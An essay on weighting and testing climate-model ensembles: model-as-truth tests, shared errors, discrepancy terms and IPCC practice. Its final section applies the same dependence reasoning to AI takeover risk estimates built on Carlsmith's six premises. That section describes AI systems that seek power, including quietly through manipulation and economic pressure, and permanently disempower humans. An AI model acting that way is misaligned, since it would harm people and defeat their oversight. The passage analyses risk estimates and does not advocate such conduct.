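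The method still depends on a judgement about errors common to all models, because the data could not determine how far the real climate lies from the consensus compared with a typical model. Huang and colleagues assumed that the two distances were about equal, as if the real climate were one more draw from the same distribution as the models. A large shared error would therefore still make the final range too narrow.

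Cressie and colleagues consider an even harder case, in which almost no direct observations exist to compare with the models. They use nine teams' estimates of how much carbon dioxide the land and oceans absorb or release. Their statistical model gives more weight to teams whose estimates vary less around the consensus, with separate weights for different regions and seasons. It can also include correlations that experts have identified between teams. Without those correlations, related teams could shift the consensus towards their own estimates and then receive high weights for being close to it.

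### Matching the method to the use

The US assessment needed one set of weights that would suit many different analyses and could be explained to a broad audience. Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti rejected the replicate Earth transformation for this purpose because each analysis would have needed its own treatment. They preferred a simple formula with cautious settings, even though more targeted weights might have narrowed some projections.

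For a general-purpose average, one vote per institution with both checks is a sensible starting point. A subset of complete simulations works better for a study of crops or rivers that needs consistent weather. Weights are most useful when the question concerns a specific quantity and the analyst can explain why the variables used to judge the models are relevant to it. A full Bayesian method makes sense if the probabilities themselves matter and someone on the team can examine its assumptions.

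Whichever method analysts use, they should report the unweighted result beside the adjusted one so readers can see how much the adjustment changed. Abramowitz and colleagues advise against weighting or selecting models unless the method has passed a test on data not used to set it up, because the risks may outweigh the benefits.

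## Testing whether the weights improve the forecast

An analyst who sets weights by comparing models with observations is calibrating the ensemble. Abramowitz and colleagues point out that most weighting and selection methods improve the match to the data used to calibrate them. For the weights to improve a projection, that improvement must carry over to data the method has not seen, called out-of-sample data.

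Weights that improve the fit to past observations may not improve the forecast. One reason is overfitting, in which a method picks up chance features of the data. In *Selecting a climate model subset to optimise key ensemble properties*, Herger, Abramowitz and colleagues (2018) chose from 81 CMIP5 runs. There are about 2 × 10²³ ways to pick 40 of them, so many that some will match the observations closely by luck. Abramowitz and colleagues suggest a naive rule of thumb of roughly ten data points per model. Thirty models would need 300 points, and more if neighbouring points are correlated, but good observations often cover 60 years or fewer.

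### What wrong weights cost

Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010) warn in *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections* that wrong weights can worsen a projection more than the best possible weights would improve it, particularly when natural variability is large. They draw on seasonal forecasting, where forecasters can check their results every year.

Weigel's *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* describes an example with two forecasting systems, one from ECMWF and one from the UK Met Office. Both had 40 years of hindcasts, which are forecasts of past seasons. An equally weighted combination predicted summer temperatures better than either system alone, and weights based on all 40 years improved the predictions further. Shorter records made the weights less certain, and with less than 20 years of hindcasts, the weighted combination did worse than the equally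 weighted one.

Weigel and colleagues also built a toy model of climate projections, in which they combined two models of different accuracy using ideal, random and worst possible weights. A simpler calculation shows why mistakes are so expensive. Suppose that models A and B have unrelated errors that average zero, with mean squared errors of 1 and 2. If A gets weight *w*, the mean squared error of the weighted average is

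*w*² × 1 + (1 − *w*)² × 2.

| Weight on A, the better model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 1/3 (the ideal weights reversed) | 1.00 |
| 1/2 (equal votes) | 0.75 |
| 2/3 (ideal) | 0.67 |
| 5/6 | 0.75 |
| 1 (B dropped) | 1.00 |

The ideal weights reduce the error by 11% compared with equal weights, while the reversed weights increase it by a third. Dropping B also increases it by a third, even though B is the worse model.

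If two models have unrelated errors, reversing their ideal weights always raises the error above that of equal weights by three times as much as the ideal weights lower it, however accurate the models are. This is because the excess error grows with the square of the distance from the ideal weights. Reversed weights are twice as far from the ideal as equal weights are, so their excess error is four times as large, a difference of three times the gain from ideal weights. An analyst who correctly identifies the better model can also do worse than equal weights by favouring that model more than twice as strongly as its accuracy justifies.

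Knutti and colleagues (2017) consider this risk a major issue only when there are few models or when a few get most of the weight. The example with two models is therefore an extreme case. Cautious weighting across dozens of models is less likely to make the forecast much worse, but it also changes the result less.

Weigel concludes that equal weights are often the safer choice for climate projections, unless what researchers can observe is clearly related to what they want to predict. He adds that equal weights still give related models extra influence.

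### Fitting on one period and checking on another

The first test uses the historical record:

1. Divide the record into two periods, such as 1950–1985 and 1986–2020.
2. Calculate the weights from the first period alone.
3. Apply them, unchanged, to the models' results for the second period.
4. Compare the error with that of an equally weighted average over the same years.

This test has the advantage of using the real climate. But greenhouse gas concentrations in the two periods may be much closer to each other than to those of 2090. Weigel notes that parameterisations that work now may become inappropriate in a warmer climate, and that processes with small effects today, such as carbon cycle feedbacks, may become highly relevant. Records of ancient climates could extend the test to other conditions, but Abramowitz and colleagues report that researchers have made little use of them for this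 purpose.

The second period may also be less independent of the models than it appears. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2010), in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, mention the concern that researchers use the same data sets to develop, evaluate and weight models. If modellers tuned their models to satellite data from the 1990s, those data have already influenced the models, even if the analyst did not use those years to calculate the weights.

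### Treating one model as reality

In a model-as-truth test, also called a perfect model test, the analyst treats one model's simulation as if it were the real climate. The simulation already extends into the future, so the analyst can check a forecast for 2090 against it today.

1. Remove near-copies from the ensemble.
2. Choose one model as the stand-in and treat its historical simulation as the observations.
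3. Weight the remaining models by comparing them with that historical simulation only.
4. Use the weights to forecast the stand-in's future, and measure the error.
5. Measure the error of an equally weighted average of the same models. For a subset, compare with the whole ensemble or with random subsets of the same size.
6. Repeat with every other model as the stand-in, and look at how often and by how much the weights helped.

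The first step matters because a near-copy makes the test far too easy. In an invented example, model A has a present temperature of 14.0 °C and projects 5.0 °C of warming, while its near-copy has 14.1 °C and projects 5.1 °C. Models C and D have present temperatures of 13.5 and 14.5 °C, and both project 3.0 °C of warming.

When A is the stand-in, its near-copy gets almost all the weight and the forecast is about 5.1 °C, compared with 3.7 °C under equal weights. The weights therefore appear to reduce the error from 1.3 °C to 0.1 °C. Without the near-copy, C and D are equally far from A and get equal weights, so the forecast is 3.0 °C with or without weighting, which is 2 °C too low. The apparent skill came entirely from the near-copy, and the archive contains no near-copy of the real Earth.

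Abramowitz and colleagues think the test is most informative when the models resemble each other about as much as they resemble the observations. Herger and colleagues tried to achieve this by using one run per institute. According to them, Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti removed each stand-in's immediate neighbours when setting the distances in their weighting formula.

### A selection that held up and one that did not

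Herger and colleagues used 81 CMIP5 runs from 38 models and 21 institutes. They chose subsets at random, by ranking runs on accuracy, and with an optimisation program that found the subset whose average was closest to the observations. For present-day temperature, the program's best subsets had 6 to 10 runs, and their averages had 10 to 20% less error than the average of all 81.

Ranking by accuracy worked much less well. The error of the average rose as the subset grew from the single best run to the best four. This happened because several of the top runs came from the same model, MPI-ESM, started from different states, and their regional biases were too similar to cancel. Some of the ranked subsets did worse than a typical random subset, even on the observations used to rank the runs.

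Herger and colleagues then ran a model-as-truth test on the optimised subsets. Each of 21 runs, one per institute, stood in for the observations in turn, and the program selected a subset of the other 20 using data from 1956–2013. The table gives the results for temperature under a high-emissions scenario.

| Selection target, 1956–2013 | Quantity to predict | Improvement over the average of all 20 runs |
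|---|---|---|
| Average temperature at each place | Average temperature, 2071–2100 | Almost as large as in the selection period |
| Temperature trend at each place | Temperature trend, 2006–2100 | Large in the selection period, but quickly lost afterwards |
| Either of these | Change from 2006–2035 to 2071–2100 | Hardly any |

Selecting by average temperature worked because the models' biases persist. A model that is 2 °C too warm in Siberia today will probably be too warm there in 2090, so leaving it out improves a forecast of Siberian temperatures. But if its error is 2 °C in both periods, it simulates the correct amount of warming, and leaving it out doesn't improve the forecast of the change.

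A successful test on future temperatures may therefore be weak evidence that the weights improve predictions of future warming. Sanderson and colleagues make a similar criticism of the replicate Earth transformation. The transformation reduced out-of-sample errors, but the test did not remove the effect of persistent present-day bias, so it did not show that the method predicts changes better than a plain average.

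The appropriate test depends on how people will use the projection. Herger and colleagues give the example of Arctic sea ice, where actual values matter because there is a clear threshold for a nearly ice-free September. Smaller present-day biases also help researchers who feed climate simulations into models of crops or rivers. For a question about climate sensitivity, the analyst should test the weights on changes.

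### Other ways a weight can fail to transfer

Weights can fail to transfer between time scales as well as between periods. A model with accurate monthly averages may simulate daily extremes badly.

Weights based on one variable are also often assumed to work for others. In its sixth assessment, the IPCC gave less weight to models that ran too warm over the historical period when it projected global temperature. But a model can have a realistic global average temperature and still put a rain belt in the wrong place. *Does discounting 'hot' climate models improve the predictive skill of climate model ensembles?* examines whether weights based on historical global temperature also work for other quantities, including changes in annual rainfall and regional temperature. The paper answers "It depends" and calls the practice dangerous for the variables it considers.

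*How climate projections change with different model subsets*, from the ARC Centre of Excellence for Climate Extremes, summarises later work by Herger and others. They found that optimising an ensemble for one variable made its estimates of other variables worse and its uncertainty ranges too narrow. They got better estimates and ranges only when they optimised for several variables separately and merged the results, which they illustrated with future Australian rainfall. This supports the suggestion by Abramowitz and colleagues to keep several subsets.

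Abramowitz and colleagues count some of their own earlier studies among those that assumed such transfers without testing them. One assumed that errors in historical maps of temperature and rainfall were informative about end-of-century global temperature. Another assumed that a seasonal climatology of several variables constrained climate sensitivity. Model-as-truth tests could have checked both assumptions.

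The same difficulty arises with regions. Herger and colleagues selected subsets of models using two temperature data sets, one covering only land and the other adding oceans to the same land data, and the resulting subsets were quite different. An analyst with measurements from only part of a region can test the weights by withholding the measurements from some locations and predicting them. Grid size matters too, since researchers who choose global models to drive a finer regional model assume that good results on a coarse grid will remain good on a fine one.

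Weights that improve an ensemble's average may not improve its spread. Researchers have compared simple averaging, performance weights and dependence weights on CMIP5 and on three ensembles they made by perturbing models in different ways. Performance weights improved the estimate of the mean but did not appear to improve the estimate of the variance, and may have made it worse. Dependence weights appeared to improve both estimates in every ensemble. This is evidence for taking dependence into account, although a better match to the mean and variance of past climate does not guarantee a better projection.

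Herger and colleagues tested the spread directly by counting how often the stand-in fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the selected subset, which should happen about 80% of the time. Subsets selected by average temperature had slightly too much spread. Small subsets selected by trend had too little, so an analyst who used them would have been overconfident, with no gain in accuracy.

### Why the test misses an error that every model has

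A model-as-truth test uses one model as a stand-in for the real Earth and measures how well a weighted average of the other models predicts it. If all the models, including the stand-in, leave out the carbon from thawing permafrost, the average can predict the stand-in's warming exactly and still be too low for the real Earth.

Let *mᵢ* be the stand-in's projection, and let *wⱼ* be the weights on the other models' projections *mⱼ*. The test measures the error

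(sum of *wⱼmⱼ*) − *mᵢ*.

Adding the same error *b* to every projection raises the stand-in's projection by *b*. It also raises the weighted average by *b*, because the weights sum to 1. The difference between them stays the same, so the test gives the same result whether *b* is zero or 3 °C. This holds for any choice of stand-in or weights.

Shared errors also make the models resemble each other more than they resemble the Earth, so a model-as-truth test can make a method look more reliable than it is. Abramowitz and colleagues therefore treat success in such a test as necessary but insufficient evidence of skill. The historical test can reveal a shared error that has already affected observed temperatures or rainfall, but neither test can reveal one that will appear only in a warmer climate.

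### A checklist for testing weights

The benchmark needs to be chosen carefully, because a weak one makes any method look good. When Herger and colleagues compared three plain averages with present-day observations, the average with one run per institute often had the largest error and the average of all 81 runs had the smallest. A likely reason is that the better CMIP5 models had more near-copies.

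Before using a set of weights, an analyst should:

- Write down the variable, region and period of interest, and whether the question concerns actual values or changes.
- Remove near-copies, then repeat the model-as-truth test with a stricter rule for what counts as one.
- Run both tests on the quantity of interest, and compare the weights with more than one plain average.
- Test the spread as well as the average.
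- Add a duplicate model, and then a poor one, to the ensemble. Sanderson and colleagues want a method whose results change as little as possible in either case.

The following results are signs that the weights have failed:

- The error falls sharply in the fitting period and hardly at all outside it.
- The weights improve forecasts of actual values but not of changes, and the question is about changes.
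- Most of the improvement comes from a few stand-ins, or disappears once their relatives are gone.
- Another reasonable set of observations gives very different weights and a different projection.
- Ranges that should contain the stand-in 80% of the time contain it much less often.

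## Allowing for errors that every model shares

Weights can keep a near-copy of a model from counting twice, but positive weights can't move the average outside the range of the models' results. In the invented example, the four models all leave out 1 °C of warming from thawing permafrost and project between 2 and 4 °C, so any average with positive weights is also between 2 and 4 °C. If the warmest model included permafrost, it would project 5 °C, which no such average can reach.

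An analyst who widens the range of projections beyond the models' own has to judge the likelihood of outcomes that no model has simulated, as *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* points out. But if the analyst leaves the range alone, people who use the projections to study floods or harvests may miss the worst cases.

### What remains after averaging

If the models' errors were unrelated, the error of their average would shrink with the square root of the number of models. Knutti and his co-authors tested this in *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, using surface temperatures for 1980–1999 from the CMIP3 models. They averaged many random subsets of different sizes and measured the typical local error of each average. The error fell considerably up to about five models and hardly changed after ten, when it was still more than half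 the error of a single model.

The square root of the earlier formula for the variance of an average gives almost the same curve. If the errors of every pair of models have a correlation of *r*, the error of the average levels off at √*r* times a single model's error as models are added. Levelling off at half a single model's error therefore implies a correlation of 0.25. The table gives the error of the average as a fraction of one model's error.

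| Models averaged | Error if *r* = 0 | Error if *r* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| 22 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 |

With 22 models, the error in the last column is 2.5 times the error for unrelated models. Knutti and his co-authors found that the average of 22 real models had two to three times the error it would have had if the models' errors were unrelated.

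Averaging the models reduced extreme local errors less effectively than small ones, and in some regions it made almost no difference. Knutti and his co-authors attribute many of the largest errors to known weaknesses, such as grid cells too coarse to represent mountains or the cold water that wells up along some coasts.

Arctic winter temperatures are an example of a large shared bias. Sansom and colleagues compared 13 CMIP5 models with estimates of the real climate for 1975–2005. Their best estimate was that winters over most of the Arctic were 2 to 3 °C warmer than the models' centre. The size of the bias is uncertain because the region has few temperature measurements. Near Devon Island in northern Canada, the estimated difference was 3.7 °C, with a 90% interval from −1.1 to 8.4 °C.

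Such problems persist in newer models. In 2025, Dunne and colleagues still described the mismatch between observed and simulated trends in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean as unexplained.

### Adding a discrepancy term

A discrepancy term is an explicit allowance for the gap between reality and what the whole ensemble represents. Sansom and colleagues credit the idea to Chandler and to Rougier and colleagues, who introduced it independently in 2013. In a simple version, the result of model *i* and the real value *o* are

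*mᵢ* = *M* + *eᵢ* and *o* = *M* + *D*,

where *M* is the models' centre, the deviations *eᵢ* have standard deviation *s*, and *D* is the discrepancy. Its exact value is unknown, so the analyst gives it a standard deviation of *κs*. Setting *κ* to 1 treats reality as one more draw from the models' distribution. A larger *κ* means that reality probably lies further from the centre than a typical model does. Rougier and colleagues suggest 1.2 for surface temperature, and Sansom and colleagues adopt that value, adding that poorly simulated processes might need more.

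The average of *n* models misses *M* with variance *s*²/*n*, and *M* misses reality with variance *κ*²*s*². The total variance is therefore

*s*²/*n* + *κ*²*s*².

Suppose the models average 3 °C of warming, with *s* = 1 °C and *κ* = 1.2. If the deviations are unrelated and follow a bell curve, the 90% intervals are:

| Number of models | Interval for the models' centre (°C) | Interval for the real climate (°C) |
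|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 ± 0.74 | 3 ± 2.11 |
| 10 | 3 ± 0.52 | 3 ± 2.04 |
| 20 | 3 ± 0.37 | 3 ± 2.01 |
| 100 | 3 ± 0.16 | 3 ± 1.98 |
| No limit | 3 ± 0 | 3 ± 1.97 |

The individual models stay just as scattered as more are added, and going from 5 models to 100 narrows the interval for the real climate by only about 6%.

Some methods give an interval only for the models' consensus. Cressie and colleagues, for example, choose weights that make this interval as narrow as possible. The interval is correct for the consensus, but an analyst who reported it as uncertainty about the climate would be far too confident. Correcting for dependence between models does not fix this. Jewson and Hawkins adjust for related models, but their "perfect ensemble assumption" sets the discrepancy to zero.

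Nobody can measure the right value of *κ* for a projection, because there are no observations of the future. Sansom and colleagues note that even the historical discrepancy changes so slowly that estimating it would take an extremely long record. Chandler proposed starting from the gap between the models and the observed climate and adding an allowance for the future. Sansom and colleagues object that a single observed gap contains very little information and may be due to chance.

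If the correlation between the models' temperature errors is about 0.25, reality today is only about 0.6 times as far from the models' centre as a typical model is. But modellers tune their models to present temperatures, so a small gap today is weak evidence that the gap in 2090 will be small.

Tying the discrepancy to the models' spread can also shrink the allowance for shared error when the risk of such error grows. If every group adopted the same cloud formula, for example, the models would agree more closely and *s* would fall, even though the models would be more likely to share an error. Rougier and colleagues guard against this by adding an amount that does not depend on the spread. Sansom and colleagues suggest that the spread within a family of closely related models might serve as a minimum.

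The selection of models matters for the same reason. Rougier and colleagues chose models similar to one they knew well, whereas Sansom and colleagues chose models that shared as few components as possible, to capture the widest range of differences. The same *κ* would probably give a smaller allowance with the first selection than with the second.

The discrepancy can shift the projection as well as widen the interval if the analyst knows something about its direction. Models that simulate colder Arctic winters tend to have more sea ice to lose, and therefore warm more. Near Devon Island, models tend to project about 0.6 °C less warming for each degree warmer their present-day temperature is. Since the real winter there seems to be 3.7 °C warmer than the models' centre, Sansom and colleagues lower the projected warming by 0.6 × 3.7 ≈ 2.2 °C, from 6.6 to about 4.4 °C.

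This correction assumes that the relationship between present temperature and future warming also holds for the real Arctic. Sansom and colleagues make that assumption only because physics explains the relationship. A pattern across models could also arise because the models all use the same simplified formula, in which case the pattern would be another shared error.

### How the IPCC reads model ranges

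The IPCC has often used judgement instead of an equation to allow for shared error. Its 2007 report set the "likely" range of warming at 40% below to 60% above the average from the big climate models. For the highest emissions scenario, an average of 4.0 °C became a range of 2.4 to 6.4 °C. The upper side was wider partly because warming may make land and oceans absorb less carbon dioxide, a feedback that most of those models did not include.

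The IPCC (2010) then held an expert meeting on combining model projections, to prepare for its next report. In that report, published in 2013, the IPCC called the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the CMIP5 models "likely", which it defines as a probability of at least 66%, although the range contains 90% of the models' distribution. Under high emissions, the range for warming by 2081–2100 was 2.6 to 4.8 °C above the 1986–2005 average.

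This rule can be translated into a value of *κ*. If the distributions are bell curves and the models' centre is well known, a 90% model range has an 83% chance of containing reality when *κ* is 1.2 and a 66% chance when *κ* is about 1.7. The IPCC's wording therefore allows for a considerably larger shared error than Rougier and colleagues suggest, though "at least 66%" is also compatible with a smaller one.

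Raw percentiles can mislead even when models share no errors. In CMIP3, uncertainty about warming appeared larger under two lower emissions scenarios than under a high one, although the opposite would be expected. *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models* attributes this to fewer models having run the high scenario. Among the models that had run all three, uncertainty for the lower scenarios was much smaller.

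For its sixth assessment, published in 2021, the IPCC relied less on the models' spread. It based its estimate of climate sensitivity on four lines of evidence:

- the physics of individual feedbacks, such as those from clouds and water vapour
- warming since the nineteenth century
- reconstructions of past climates, including ice ages
- relationships across models between something observable and climate sensitivity.

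The IPCC did not count the models' own climate sensitivities as a separate line of evidence. Its best estimate of sensitivity was 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C and a very likely range (at least 90%) of 2 to 5 °C. Sensitivities in the CMIP6 models ranged from about 1.8 to 5.6 °C. To project global temperature, the IPCC combined CMIP6 results, adjusted for how well the models matched past warming, with results from a simple climate model set to the assessed sensitivity.

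Evidence from outside the ensemble can expose errors that comparing models would miss. For example, a flaw in a widely used cloud formula would not change how cold the last ice age was. But the lines of evidence are not completely independent, because researchers use climate models to estimate how much the geographical pattern of recent warming has limited that warming, and to translate ice-age cooling into a sensitivity for today's warmer climate. A shared error could therefore still affect more than one line of evidence.

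### Reporting the whole set without weights

Manski, Sanstad and DeCanio (2021), in *Addressing Partial Identification in Climate Modeling and Policy Analysis*, propose keeping all the models' results without assigning them probabilities. Econometricians call a quantity partially identified if the data and believable assumptions narrow it to a set of values but not to a single one. Stronger assumptions, such as a particular set of weights, would narrow the set further but make the conclusion less credible.

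Manski and colleagues think modellers combine projections partly in the belief that policymakers need a single forecast. They argue that a policymaker can choose a single policy without one, and describe two rules for doing so. Under the min-max rule, the policymaker picks the policy whose worst possible cost is lowest. The min-max regret rule uses a policy's regret, which is how much more it would cost than the best policy for whichever model turned out to be right. The policymaker picks the policy whose worst possible regret is smallest.

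An example of the rules reduces each of six climate models to one number, its warming per unit of total carbon emissions. In this example, the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the cut, and damages rise with the square of warming.

A smaller invented example uses the same kinds of curves. Model H projects twice as much warming as model L for the same emissions, so damages without any cuts are 4 under L and 16 under H. Halving emissions costs 1 and reduces damages to a quarter under either model. Eliminating emissions costs 4 and prevents all damages.

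| Policy | Total cost if L is right | Total cost if H is right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cuts | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| Halve emissions | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Eliminate emissions | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Min-max selects eliminating emissions, because its worst cost, 4, is the lowest. Min-max regret selects halving them, which is the best policy if L is right and costs only 1 more than the best if H is right.

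This approach avoids double counting without measuring how similar the models are. Adding ten copies of H would not change the table, because the rules depend only on which answers are in the set, not on how often each occurs. For the same reason, one badly flawed model can determine the policy.

The set still includes only answers that at least one model gives. Suppose both models leave out a feedback and the real climate warms three times as much as L. Damages without cuts are then 36, and halving emissions costs 1 + 9 = 10, compared with 4 for eliminating them. The largest regret from halving rises from 1 to 6, and eliminating emissions becomes the min-max regret choice. Manski and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only "known unknowns". An analyst who suspects a shared omission has to add a possibility to the set by hand, which takes the same kind of judgement as choosing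 a discrepancy term.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether agreement among imperfect models is evidence that they are right. The biologist Richard Levins (1966) argued that it is in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, writing that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". He reasoned that every model of a population simplifies, but if several models with different simplifications lead to the same result, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification.

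Orzack and Sober (1993) objected to Levins's reasoning in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. If one of the models is known to be true, anything that all the models imply must be true. But if all the models may be false, it is unclear why their agreement should count as evidence. They might agree because they share an assumption, and Levins had not explained what would make the "lies" independent.

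Taken literally, the objection would rule out learning anything from agreement among climate models, because none is true in every detail. But a model with errors can still be right about a particular question, such as whether a region will become drier. Parker (2011) therefore asks in *When Climate Models Agree* whether at least one model in an ensemble is likely to be right about a given hypothesis. If so, and if all the models agree that the hypothesis is true, it is likely to be true.

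A good record of similar predictions could support that claim, as could an ensemble designed to cover the plausible ways of representing the climate. Parker finds neither ground adequate for long-term projections, because nobody has been able to check a series of century-long forecasts and the ensembles were not designed to cover the possibilities. She concludes that agreement among the models of the time did not by itself show that an interesting hypothesis about future climate was likely, or justify much more confidence in it. The hypothesis might still have good support from physics or observations.

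Lloyd (2015), in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue*, replies that agreement among models can count as evidence when it comes with other support. In her example, climate models differ in many respects, but they all include the effect of greenhouse gases and reproduce the observed twentieth-century warming. Separate evidence also supports many of their other assumptions. In her view, this combination supports greenhouse gases as the cause of the warming.

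Lloyd's argument is strong for that example because the outcome is known and laboratory measurements confirm that carbon dioxide absorbs heat radiation. Sharing well-tested physics does no harm, as Abramowitz and colleagues also hold. Her argument is less useful for a projection of regional rainfall, where nobody has yet observed the outcome and the models may share a doubtful formula as well as sound physics.

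Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, replies more generally that a further result adds support if it helps to rule out a rival explanation of the earlier results. When the botanist Robert Brown saw tiny particles from pollen jiggling in water, one possible explanation was that they were alive. Testing more pollen would not have settled the matter, but he found the same motion in powdered rock, which counted against that explanation.

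The same reasoning applies to models. Suppose one model projects a drier Mediterranean, and an analyst thinks the drying is equally likely to be real or a product of the model's thundercloud formula. If the drying is real, any other model has a 90% chance of showing it. If it comes from the formula, a model with the same formula also has a 90% chance of showing it, but a model with a different formula has only a 50% chance.

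- If a second model with the same formula agrees, the probability that the drying is real stays at 50%, and ten more such models would not change it.
- If a model with a different formula agrees, the probability rises to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%.
- If three models with three different formulas agree, and their chances of showing a false drying are unrelated, it rises to 0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³), or about 85%.

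Agreement between models is informative about a possible mistake if the models differ in the assumption that might be wrong, even if they share others. Comparing two models with the same ocean component but different cloud formulas can still show whether a result depends on the cloud formula.

An analyst can apply this condition by listing the assumptions that could wrongly produce the result, then checking a lineage table to see which of them vary across the ensemble. For the Mediterranean, the list might include the thundercloud formula, the size of the grid cells and the way plants respond to extra carbon dioxide. If the drying appears with several cloud formulas and on both coarse and fine grids, it is less likely to come from an error in either. If every model treats plants in the same way, their agreement can't rule out a mistake in that treatment. The analyst then needs a model that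 treats plants differently, evidence from outside the ensemble, or a wider range.

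## Whether AI takeover estimates built on one list of premises are independent

Climate modellers can check their models against a century or more of measurements, but people who estimate the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems permanently take power away from humans, have no past takeovers to study. Many of them break the outcome into steps, a method called risk decomposition. Much of this work uses the same list of six steps, so estimates with different names may be related, like climate models with a common ancestor.

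### Carlsmith's six premises

The list comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith is concerned with existential catastrophe, which he loosely defines as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to humanity. In his scenario, the catastrophe comes from AI systems with three properties:

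- They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives.
- They understand reasonably well what they could achieve by gaining power over humans.

He calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". They are misaligned if problems with their objectives lead them to seek power in ways nobody intended.

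Carlsmith gave each premise a probability on the supposition that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building aligned ones is much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
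| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The probabilities of related premises can be multiplied as long as each one assumes the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith gives the fourth premise 65% assuming the third is true, and would presumably give it much less if alignment were easy.

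The total of about 5% is one person's estimate from April 2021. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the report's individual premises. He calls the original numbers unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and the total ranged from about 1% when he used low values for every premise to about 40% when he used high ones.

He also considers the product a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. For example, somebody might deploy a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for such cases, which is a small discrepancy term set by judgement. It does not cover other kinds of catastrophe, such as AI that gives too much power to the wrong people.

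### What later estimates took from the list

Open Philanthropy asked other AI safety researchers to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probabilities of its premises. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, the reviewers' overall estimates had a median of 9.15% but varied enormously. A few reviewers were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem, and their entries in the comparison are blank. The others used his premises with their own probabilities.

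Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of forecasting nearer-term events, have also estimated the probabilities of the premises. Their background was different, but they answered the same questions.

For an essay called "Dissolving" AI Risk, a health economist who writes as Froolow searched two forums popular with AI safety researchers for models that set out the steps to an AI catastrophe and put a probability on each. The search found eleven, which were Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it. Froolow then surveyed 42 people, 14 of whom described themselves as experts. The survey kept Carlsmith's steps but dropped the 2070 deadline and separated losing control of an AI from deliberate misuse of one.

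Froolow's main change was to replace the single probability for each step with the whole spread of answers. With this change, the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%, although the people surveyed mostly gave much higher figures. To see how this can happen, suppose a catastrophe takes two steps, each with a probability of 50%, which gives a product of 25%. An analyst who is unsure might think that each probability is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The four possible products are then 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their average is still 25%.

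The Analytica model, an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument named after the software it runs in, shows the same effect. As uncertainty about his six probabilities grows, the median estimate of overall risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the average hardly moves. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which presents the model, argues that decisions should use the average, so the apparent fall in risk is an illusion. The effect reverses if the argument lists things that must all go right for humanity to survive, because extra uncertainty then lowers the median chance of survival.

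The builders of the Analytica model reworded some of the steps but kept the six inputs and the multiplication. They added a way to blend the result with what they call outside-view arguments, which put AI risk in a broader class of cases. One such argument concerns how often past predictions of catastrophe came true, and another how well people have predicted the effects of new technologies. Users choose how much weight to give these arguments, and can use Carlsmith's numbers, the reviewers' or their own.

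The list is also used outside numerical estimates. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) organises its evidence around claims that it describes as closely related, but not identical, to Carlsmith's premises, and matches the two in a table. Software can also extract an argument from a text and redraw it as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which probabilities depend on which. A network extracted from Carlsmith's report would look new and might make the links between premises easier to study, but it would still use his premises.

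The lineage table below is an illustration compiled from these descriptions, not taken from a published source. It includes a second essay by Froolow, which changes the order of events.

| Estimate | Outcome and date | Premises | Order of events | Source of the numbers | People asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Six | Fixed | His judgement, informed by Open Philanthropy's work on AI progress | Himself |
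| His reviewers | The same | The same six | Fixed | Their judgement | AI safety researchers |
| Superforecasters | The same | The same six | Fixed | Their judgement | Superforecasters |
| Froolow, first essay | Catastrophe from out-of-control AI, no deadline | The same steps | Fixed | Survey | 42 people interested in AI risk |
| Froolow, second essay | The same, with AI invented by 2070 | The same steps, plus a solution to alignment and other catastrophes | Alignment or catastrophe can come first | The same survey, plus published estimates of other risks | The same 42 |
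| Analytica model | Carlsmith's outcome; the user can change the date | Six, partly reworded, plus outside-view arguments | Fixed | Carlsmith, his reviewers and the user | Nobody new, apart from the user |

### Reasons to treat the estimates as dependent

As the last column shows, the Analytica model reuses the reviewers' answers, so averaging its output with the reviewers' own totals would count those answers twice. Froolow's two essays also draw on the same survey. Six rows in a table of published estimates would therefore represent only four groups of people and mostly one list of steps.

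The estimates also share the list's omissions. An organiser of a workshop on the Analytica model reported that the step involving $1 trillion of damage fitted some takeover scenarios badly. In one of these, AI systems gain power quietly through manipulation and economic pressure, and might never cause damage that anyone would count. The participants also worried that focusing on power-seeking systems overlooks catastrophes that arise from rapid social or technological change without any single culprit.

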